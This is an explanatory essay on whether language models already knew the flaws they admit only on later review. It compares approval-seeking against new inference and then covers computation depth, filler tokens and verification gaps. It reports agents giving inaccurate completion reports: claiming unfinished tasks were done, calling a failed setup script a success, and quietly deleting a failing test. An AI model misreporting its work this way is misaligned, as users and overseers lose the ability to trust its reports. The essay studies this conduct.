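# Extra reasoning and context when a language model reviews its own finished output

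## The observation and the two ways to explain it

People now use large language models, which generate text, for jobs that take hours, such as writing software, building datasets or reviewing long documents. The model usually hands over the finished work with a short account of what it did. If the user then asks whether anything is wrong with the work, the model often names flaws that the account did not mention. One explanation is that the model had already identified the flaws but withheld them because training had rewarded work that looks good. Another is that it found them only when asked.

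The *original generation* is the run in which the model produces the work and delivers it to the user. A *post hoc review* is a later run in which someone asks the model about that work. The *artifact* is the finished output that the reviewer can read, such as an answer, a program or a report.

### Immediate admissions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described the pattern in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he ran as *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps and can run commands and edit files. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then declared the task finished. In its closing message, it often listed many completed items, sometimes with checkmarks, and said little or nothing about the gaps.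 But when Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically answered at once that it had not.

Two of Greenblatt's other cases show how much the flaws can differ. In one, an agent was setting up new development machines with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported the job as done. When Greenblatt found that the machines did not work and asked about them, the agent's reply showed that it had the information about the failure. In the other case, agents built a dataset of questions meant to require chaining several facts together, but each question already contained one of the intermediate answers. The agent presented a tidy sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but it named the problem immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

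Greenblatt sees something good in the quick admission, since the model does not lie when asked directly. He also thinks it implies that the model might have known "at some level" that it was not finishing the task, but he writes that it is unclear whether this understanding was "saliently available" earlier to the model or to its persona, the assistant character it presents to users. He adds that his use is unusual, because he often runs agents unsupervised for long stretches on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. For many of his examples, he cannot tell how much is due to bad motivation and how much to limited ability.

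His account is one experienced user's impression, but later measurements confirm that agents deliver misleading reports, including agents newer than the ones he used. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve frontier agents to review collections of code or text. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in roughly four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Misreporting looks much less common in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. But Zhang counted only severe cases, whereas Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap on a test designed to expose such gaps.

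These measurements compare an agent's report with the record of its run, without needing to settle what the model knew. An *overclaim* here is a report of work that the record shows the agent did not do. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of false completion reports, likewise treats them as mismatches between report and record, not as evidence of intentional deception. Inferring what the model knew from a mismatch requires some understanding of how a model writes and what is in its context when it answers a follow-up question.

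### How a model writes, and what it reads when someone asks again

A language model processes text in small pieces called *tokens*. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts the average English token at about three quarters of a word. To produce one token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A report of 1,500 words therefore takes about 2,000 forward passes, and each word is fixed before the later ones are written.

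The number of layers also limits how much sequential work a single pass can do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes the longest chain of computation that a standard model can complete without writing anything down, which grows in proportion to the number of layers. If a check needs more consecutive steps than that, the model has to write out tokens and read them back.

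A model's *context* is everything it can read while it generates, including the user's instructions, the results of any commands the agent has run and the model's own output so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. On recent Claude models, it can hold up to a million tokens. Each new turn in a conversation takes the whole earlier conversation as input, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the model reads the work it delivered earlier. Answering questions does not change the model itself, so anything carried over from the original generation to the review must come through this text.

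Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, text that the model produces for its own use before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives the usual length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users often cannot see the trace. OpenAI offers only summaries of it, and Anthropic, on its recent models, leaves it out of the response unless the developer asks for a summary.

Whether the reasoning trace is still available at review time depends on the system. In the example conversation in OpenAI's guide, the software discards the reasoning after each step. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default from Opus 4.5 onwards but removes it for older Opus models. If the trace is still in the context, a reviewer's admission may only repeat a remark it made earlier. Without the trace, the reviewer must work from the artifact and the visible record. Anthropic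 keeps the reasoning by default for the models in Greenblatt's account, so in some of his cases the model may have been able to consult it.

Developers first *pretrain* a model on a very large body of text, where its only task is to predict the next token. This gives the model most of its knowledge, but Anthropic's *Glossary* describes models at this stage as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then train the model further by reward. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's preferences, such as rankings of two or more texts. For tasks such as mathematics and code, developers also use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the result is correct.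 In both cases the reward depends on what the grader can see or test, and not directly on what the model had recognised about its own work.

### Three senses of "the model knew"

Suppose a woman tries to name the small plastic tube at the end of a shoelace and cannot. A friend shows her a list of words, and she immediately points to "aglet". In one sense she knew the word all along, because nobody taught it to her in between. But she wasn't hiding it, because the word was not in her mind while she was searching for it.

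The same distinctions apply to a language model. *Stored knowledge* is what some suitable question can get the model to say, whether or not it was using that knowledge at the time. An *active representation* is information present in the model's internal state while it was generating. *Withheld knowledge* is an active representation of the flaw that the model used in deciding what to say but left out of its output. The woman with the shoelace had only stored knowledge. If she had thought of the word but kept it to herself so that her friend could win a quiz, it would have been withheld knowledge.

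Each sense requires a different kind of evidence. A correct answer to a later question is enough to show stored knowledge. To show an active representation, a researcher has to examine the original generation, either in the reasoning trace or in the numbers inside the network. To show withheld knowledge, the researcher also has to show that the information influenced the choice of what to report, because information can be present in a model's internal state without affecting its next words.

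A session in Zhang's collection comes close to meeting all of these conditions. An agent was asked to update a set of software tests. In its reasoning, it wrote that it had removed a failing test and that most of the core functionality remained intact. It then told the user, with a checkmark, that it had converted the integration tests, and the quoted part of the report does not mention the deletion. The written reasoning shows an active representation of the deletion moments before the report, but not why the model omitted it. The model may have done so because the deletion would look bad, or because it judged the deletion too minor for a summary. The answer to Greenblatt's question about the full instructions is weaker evidence because it came after delivery and on its own shows only stored knowledge.

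### Two hypotheses

On the *new-inference reading*, the model works out the flaw during the review and had not recognised it while producing the work. If so, a fresh copy of the model given the same work and question should find roughly the same flaws as the copy that produced it. Reviewers with more room to reason should find more flaws. The traces and internal states from the original generation should contain no sign of the flaw.

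On the *approval-seeking reading*, the model omitted the flaw because training rewarded work that looks good. It may have recognised the flaw, or only been disposed to pass over it. If this reading is right, the model should omit flaws mainly where disclosing them would reduce approval and a grader would be unlikely to notice them. Changing what training rewards should also change how candid the reports are, even if the model has the same material to read and the same amount of computation. If the model did recognise the flaw, some sign of that should appear before the final report.

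Greenblatt's cases offer some support for both hypotheses. He finds that agents are most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where a reader could not immediately tell whether the part was complete. The approval-seeking hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the trickier parts are also where a model is most likely to go wrong without noticing. The setup script case is harder to explain as new inference, because the errors were already in the output the agent received when it ran the script. Even so, the agent may simply have lost track of them. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as a context grows longer, and a few lines of error text can be a very small part of what an agent has read by the time it writes its report.

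Both readings can also be partly true. Different flaws may have different explanations, so a model might miss a subtle mistake in a proof but notice that it never opened a file and not mention it. Both readings can also apply to a single flaw. If training has favoured reports that end in a confident list of achievements, the model may write such a report whether or not the work is sound, and it need not recognise the particular flaw to do so. When the user later asks about problems, the model looks for them and finds the flaw through new inference. Greenblatt holds a similar view. He suspects that what he calls "apparent-success-seeking" comes mostly from "subconscious" drives and heuristics rather than from an aim the model is actively pursuing.

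So training could encourage flattering reports even if the new-inference reading is right and the model had not noticed the flaw, and evidence for one does not rule out the other. The two readings contradict each other only on whether the model had already recognised this particular flaw when it wrote its report.

### What changes between the two runs

A post hoc review differs from the original generation in three ways. First, the model runs new forward passes on the finished work, and often produces a new reasoning trace. Second, it can read the work from beginning to end, whereas while writing it had only the part written so far. Third, the user originally asked it to do a task and hand over the result, but now asks whether something is wrong, so reporting a problem is what the user requested, even if it would have been out of place in a cheerful summary of the work.

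A follow-up question in an ordinary conversation usually changes all three at once, so an immediate admission is compatible with either explanation. Which of the three change, and by how much, still varies from case to case. When Greenblatt asked to see the faulty dataset, the agent put a sample into the conversation without commenting on it. When he later asked about issues, the sample was already there to read, but the question was new and the model had another round of computation to answer it.

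## More computation at review

A reviewer that writes out its reasoning can complete longer calculations than a model that has to answer at once, even when both are copies of the same network. It may therefore find an error that neither could find in a single forward pass. How well this explains why a model admits a flaw only at review depends on how much computation the flaw takes to find and how much the model had already used before it delivered the work.

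### Why written tokens add computation

In one forward pass, a network with L layers can perform about L steps in a row when each step depends on the one before. A longer input gives every layer more numbers to process in parallel, but it does not add layers, so the limit on sequential steps stays the same.

Writing a token lengthens the chain, because the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass reached only in its last layer. A model that writes T intermediate tokens before its answer makes T + 1 passes in succession:

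- With no intermediate tokens, it has about L dependent steps.
- With T intermediate tokens, it has about L(T + 1) dependent steps.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) examines several models, including Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. That model has about 94 dependent steps if it answers at once, and about 94,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes text generation as a circuit made of successive copies of the network. Multiplying layers by tokens gives an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. A token helps only if it records something that a later pass needs.

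He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limit directly in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on a task equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Without writing anything down, a network with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30 and one with eight layers about 110. The networks could follow more rotations than they had layers, probably because a layer can combine several neighbouring rotations at once. So L is the number of rounds of work, each of which may cover several of the steps a person would write.

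Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation answered correctly at every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with meaningless text, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the level of guessing. Networks that had learned to write down only some of the intermediate orientations also did no better than guessing.

### What the complexity results cover

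Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out mathematically how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate tokens, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their analysis keeps the network's depth fixed while the input length, n, grows without limit.

| Intermediate tokens | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
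| Proportional to log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least everything that a finite automaton can do |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can imitate every such machine on inputs of every length if it has to answer immediately. A transformer that writes one intermediate token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, can imitate that machine.

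The theorems are less informative about the models people use. The positive results prove that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but training may never find them. The limits do apply to trained models, but only once the input is long enough, so a real model might still solve every case of practical size in one pass. A model with plenty of tokens can also write down wrong steps, which the theorems do not rule out.

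### An example in which only computation differs

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of 384, 217, 905, 468, 731, 156, 829 and 640, and tells it to reply with only the number. The model replies 4,230. A second copy of the model then checks the total, with no limit on how much it can write. It writes the running totals 601, 1,506, 1,974, 2,705, 2,861, 3,690 and 4,330, compares the last one with the stated answer, and reports that the answer is 100 too low.

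Both copies have the same eight numbers and the same knowledge of arithmetic. The reviewer can also see the stated total but doesn't need it until the final comparison. The seven running totals account for the difference between their results. The first copy may never have had 4,330 anywhere in its internal state, so it may have had nothing to withhold.

The first copy's mistake was not inevitable, however. A network with dozens of layers has room to add eight numbers in three rounds, adding four pairs, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last two subtotals. Whether it gets the sum right depends on what it learned to do in a single pass.

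Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on problems of about this size, using arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. The models saw ten solved examples, with answers but no working, and then had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got about 47% right.

### Repeated problems and filler tokens

Greenblatt then gave the models more text to process without letting them write any reasoning. In one version, the prompt stated the problem ten times. In another, it added the numbers from 1 to 100 as *filler tokens*, which are text with no bearing on the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the arithmetic problems.

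| Model | Problem stated once | Stated ten times | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |

Models became able to use the extra text fairly recently. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. The gains also level off quickly. Opus 4.5 scored about 60% whether the problem appeared in the prompt five times or forty.

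Written reasoning helps far more than repeats or filler. On a separate set of 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% when it answered immediately, 51% with either repeats or filler, and about 91% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning. This fits the formula, since extra input lets the network do more work in parallel but does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler between a question and the space for its answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help. The researchers could read intermediate values of the calculation from the internal states at the filler positions. When they transplanted those states from one problem to another, the answers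 often changed, so the model was using them. The pattern looked like the model's usual single-pass calculation spread over more positions, and unlike a written derivation.

Gains from filler don't always come from extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but the best kind of filler varied with the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question, so the benefit there didn't come from working on the question at those positions. Some lists of words used as filler made another model abandon the required answer format and score close to zero.

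### How the review budget affects error detection

Calculating an answer is only a proxy for finding a flaw. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested review itself in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 *patches*, or proposed changes to a program, at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

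The models caught more of the wrong patches at higher effort. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, a difference of 12 patches. The rate for Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, fell from 78% to 51%. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 65% to 49%, but that difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, and it caught only one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium.

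These figures overstate what reasoning alone contributes. The effort setting also influences how many commands a reviewer runs, and these reviewers could write and run their own tests, so some of the improvement may come from new observations. The standard for counting a patch as wrong is also disputable. For 32 of the 55 patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those patches, the advantage of high effort over low is not statistically supported for any of the three models.

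Reviewing mathematical proofs depends more on reasoning. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of the time had written for olympiad-level problems. AI reviewers then marked the same steps. The score combined the share of correct steps a reviewer accepted with the share of incorrect steps it rejected, so a reviewer that approved everything would score zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its low reasoning level and 74.6 at its high level. The smaller gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9.

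Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many short reviews could replace a long one. They took a majority vote on each step of the proof across up to 16 low-effort reviews by gpt-oss-20B. This was hardly better than a single short review. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so more time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments. The formula fits this explanation, because 16 separate reviews use more computation in total but none has a longer chain of computation.

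Repeated reviews can also fail because they make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges. So the poor result of voting does not prove that the short reviews lacked depth. Repetition can also help. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, going from one verdict per candidate solution to eight raised accuracy from about 0.43 to 0.48.

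A system can also reject a piece of work if any one of its reviews finds an error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this rule and notes that each extra review can only add objections, so the system misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. The same risk applies when a user keeps asking a model whether anything else is wrong, because some of the flaws it reports later may not exist.

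### Computation before delivery

So far the comparison has been between a model that answers at once and one that reasons first. In much current work, though, the model that produces the output also reasons at length. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 103-token program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer to a mathematics or programming problem.

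A review may find few errors after a first attempt with so much computation. Yang and colleagues let two models criticise and revise their answers within a limit four times as large. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 correct to 48, and Qwen3-Next from 31 to 30. On 100 programming problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got one fewer correct after revision, and Qwen3-Next got the same number. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, likewise found that a longer first attempt did about as well as a short attempt followed by a check.

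A model can use a lot of computation on a task without examining a particular flaw. The computation that matters is what went into the check that would have exposed the flaw. In the Qwen3-32B example, the model used 2,923 tokens to revise its code while reasoning but only 211 to check the finished solution. An agent might use 50,000 tokens on a task without testing whether two of its figures agree, and a reviewer might then find the contradiction using 200.

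Skipping a check can be better when the token limit is low. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with a system that also planned and checked its answers to financial questions. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right, while the other system scored almost nothing because planning left no room for an answer. The extra steps began to help at a limit somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. At the other extreme, the verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, more than eight times as many as one attempt at a solution.

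The model also has to be able to use the tokens well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions. Training the smallest model to solve problems barely changed its accuracy as a judge, from 45.6% to 46.0%, whereas training it to judge raised its accuracy to 62.3%. The pattern was less clear in larger models. Training to solve problems made a 3-billion-parameter model a worse judge and a 7-billion-parameter model a better one.

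### The speed of an admission

Greenblatt's agents often admitted at once that they had not finished. One could argue that this supports the approval-seeking reading, because a model that needed no time to find the flaw could have found it just as easily before delivery, and so must already have known about it.

An immediate reply limits what the review can have added. If the model's first word is "no" and no reasoning came before it, the model had only the passes over the user's question and the one that produced the word. Its passes over the work came before the question, so they could not draw on it. This leaves no room to work out seven running totals. He et al. make a related point about single-pass checkers. Such a checker can confirm a written chain of reasoning if every step follows easily from earlier ones, because it can check all the steps in parallel. If it sees only the conclusion,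 it can judge it reliably only when it could have solved the problem in one pass.

A model could notice some flaws in a single pass. For example, an agent's context may contain an instruction to run the tests but no sign that it ran them, or it may still contain an error message.

But it doesn't follow that the model already knew. The model could have made a one-pass check at many points during the original generation, but it may not have, since those passes were producing the next word of a program or a report. Similarly, the woman in the shoelace example recognised "aglet" immediately without having had it in mind.

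The user may also underestimate how much computation the review involved. A reply that begins with "no" may follow hundreds of tokens of hidden checking, and a coding agent may have inspected its files again. Even without hidden reasoning, only the first word is immediate. The model takes many more passes to write the list of flaws that follows, and it may work out most of them as it writes. The initial "no" could be little more than a guess that something in a long piece of work is unfinished.

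The number of visible tokens is also an unreliable measure of how much a model computed during the original generation. Models of late 2025 could solve many problems in one pass that earlier models could not, and the filler experiments found intermediate results at positions where the text was only dots. A reasoning trace that never mentions a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model never detected it, particularly if the flaw takes only a few steps to detect. If detecting the flaw takes a long calculation, the absence of those steps from the trace is stronger evidence, because the model would probably have had to write them down.

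## A finished text to read

Even with no extra computation, a reviewer can read the whole work, which the author could not do for most of the original generation. Some flaws do not exist until the work is complete, and an answer can be easier to check than to find. How much of the reviewer's advantage this explains depends on whether the author could have read the same text before delivering it.

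### Writing from left to right

A model cannot take back a token after adding it to the text. Suppose it begins a report with "The delay had three causes" and then describes four. The opening sentence is wrong, but nothing in the text contradicted it when the model wrote it. Unless the model had already planned all four causes, its internal state at that point cannot have represented the mismatch.

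When the model describes the fourth cause, the opening sentence is already in its context, so it could detect the conflict. But it is using its forward passes to produce the next words of the paragraph and may never compare the two sentences. A model reviewing the finished paragraph can compare them from its first token.

Committing to an answer early can also cause later errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT model 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time and then justified that answer. When the researchers asked whether 9,677 is prime, it wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a new session, the researchers asked about each false claim separately, for example whether 13 is a factor of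 9,677. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

These models had the stored knowledge to reject their own claims. But GPT-4 seems to have produced the false factorisation because it had to support its "no", and nothing suggests that it had tested 13 and hidden the result. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a finished text, because the new session also removed the earlier answer and asked a narrower question.

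Models that reason before answering can avoid much of this. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, errors disappeared on one of the three sets of questions and fell to at most 10% on another and at most 30% on the third. A model can use its reasoning as a draft, and an agent can also reopen a file and edit it. Left-to-right commitment therefore matters most for text that a model writes once and sends.

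### Checking an answer and finding one

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 usually takes a search. Someone who tries each prime number in turn reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. One multiplication also rules out a wrong answer such as 81 × 99, which equals 8,019, but it doesn't reveal the right factors. A reviewer may therefore recognize that a piece of work is wrong without being able to do it better.

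Some answers are harder to check. If the author says that 8,051 has no factors, the reviewer has nothing to multiply and may have to search for factors itself. The same is true of many claims about real work, such as "the program handles every input" or "nothing is missing". A single counterexample would refute such a claim, but the reviewer has to find it.

A model can learn to check answers it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small language model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones but could not generate any correct routes itself.

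The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges given ones. One way to measure it is to let a model filter its own answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then reviews its answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 it accepted, 60% are right, which is 20 percentage points better than before. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this the verifier gain:

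gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version in which the reviewer can also give scores. It also reports the gain as a fraction of the room for improvement. In the example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is one third.

Some measurements with the same name do not involve reading. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares the accuracy of a single answer with that of an answer selected from several, and the selection can be by majority vote. Voting can produce a gap even if no model examines an answer.

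An easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested this with small sudoku puzzles, where checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, but the three smaller versions gained essentially nothing.

Another reason newer models may gain little from reviewing their own answers is that they have already checked them while writing, which leaves less to find in a second reading. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that self-review brought the smallest gains, while reviewing the work of an unrelated model brought the largest. They searched the original answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older model families.

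The phrases do not prove that a useful check took place. Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most such phrases had little effect on the final answer. The stronger models that Lu and colleagues tested were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which could equally explain the small gains.

### Recognising facts

Extra reasoning often does little to help a model recall a name or a number, so facts offer a way to separate the benefit of reading a finished answer from the benefit of more computation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts to control how often each model had seen them. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded statements of each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the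 correct cure when the question included it, and reject a false one.

The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. With very little training they could do neither. With more training, a model could judge a fact well above chance while almost never producing it, and with enough, most could do both. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

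However, after the researchers updated a fact in the training data, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A reviewer with this problem could approve an outdated statement.

To see whether the same pattern appears in flagship models, Davidson and colleagues asked them about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write about some of these more than others, which gives a rough indication of how often a model saw them in training. Older and less widely reported facts tended to be ones the models could recognise but not reliably produce.

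A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the average scores are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. The last column below shows how a model would score if it recognised only the facts it could also produce and guessed the rest.

| Model | Facts produced (%) | Statements judged correctly (%) | Expected without a gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
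| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |

On average, then, the two large models judged statements about as well as they would have with no gap. The smallest model has the largest difference between the first two columns, but its judgments were worse than guessing. A gap appears in the middle range. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. With no gap, it would have answered 75% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but it answered 84% correctly.

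Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not have the same effect. The share of facts it produced stayed at 45%. It accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%. So a candidate answer can help where more reasoning does not, although the model may also become too willing to agree with it.

Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on factual questions, where filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough to produce as well as recognise them, but this seems inconsistent with the largest model's accuracy of 41%. A more likely reason is that the models in the earlier study judged their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the statements. When a model gives a wrong answer, it has already treated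 that answer as plausible. A post hoc review is closer to the earlier study, so a model may gain little from rereading facts it got wrong.

### Which errors a reviewer catches

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, then judge samples of the solutions. Wrong solutions were much harder to detect when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic mistakes, while strong models tended to carry an early error through a consistent argument.

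A reviewer can find a contradiction by reading the text. If a solution overlooks a case but reasons correctly from there, the reviewer may have to solve the problem again, with little help from the finished text. A capable model reviewing its own output will mostly face this harder kind of error.

Reviewers accepted a larger share of correct solutions when problems were easy, but most models showed no clear trend with difficulty in how often they rejected wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in this new solution. So when a model rejects its own finished work, the mistake may be in the review.

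This method can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the reviewer always chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own, and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason reviewers scored below chance on hard reasoning problems with few options.

### When generation outperforms verification

In some cases a model is better at producing work than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported that older language and image models could generate impressive work without understanding it equally well. In the training experiment by Chen and colleagues, practice at solving problems did not improve models' judgment of their own solutions as much as it improved their problem solving. Practice at judging did help models solve problems, and with it the smallest model solved an average of 21.7%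 across six tests, compared with 20.2% after ordinary training in problem solving.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether having a finished text in context is enough for a model to review it well. They asked a model to write a mathematical proof and then assess it in the same output. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate model, trained to check proofs, easily found flaws. However, it could use outside criticism to improve the proof.

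The researchers then changed the training so that about a quarter of the reward depended on an accurate self-assessment. The retrained model usually identified real problems in the proofs it could not complete. The model had the proof in its context both before and after this change, so the text alone cannot explain the improvement.

A review in the original conversation may be at a further disadvantage. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving mathematical theorems, reports that a model that wrote and checked a proof in one session tended to accept its own argument. In the developers' earliest attempts, the same model checked its proofs in separate calls, and it still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no figures for either arrangement, but these observations suggest that a model's habits of reasoning can mislead it even without the earlier conversation.

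### The artifact and new evidence

A reviewer sometimes receives information that the author didn't have and that isn't in the output itself. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes when the user runs it, because the user has an older version of some software. The user pastes in the error message, and the model immediately explains the fault. If nobody had told the model which version the user had, it could not have found this fault by reading the program more carefully.

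A complaint can also help without adding any fact about the work. If a user writes that the totals in the third column look wrong, the error may already have been visible in the table. But the complaint directs the model to that column and gives it reason to expect an error there. The model might have missed the error if asked only for a general review.

Comments from another reader are an intermediate case. The proof checker used by Shao and colleagues had only the problem and the proof, so its criticism contained no new observation of the kind a test run adds. It did give the author the result of an inference that the author had not made.

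Greenblatt's question about the setup script combined his discovery that the machines did not work, which was new to the agent, with the script's error messages, which the agent already had.

Repeated self-review can soon stop helping if there is no new evidence. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had accepted themselves, and the benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This shows that a model may gain little from its own judgments once it has used the information they contain. Because this was a training experiment, it does not show how often a user can usefully repeat a question.

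### Reports on completed work

The argument from having a finished text to read is strongest for flaws in what the model is currently writing. It is much weaker for an agent's report on completed work, because the agent has already made its edits and run its commands. The record is normally in its context, so it can read the finished work before it starts the report.

| Flaw | When the agent first has what it needs to notice the flaw |
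|---|---|
| An essay's opening contradicts its ending | When it writes the ending |
| A program calls a function with the wrong inputs | When it has written both the function and the call |
| A program crashes only on the user's computer | When the user reports the crash |
| The agent did not open a file it had to review | Before it starts the closing report |

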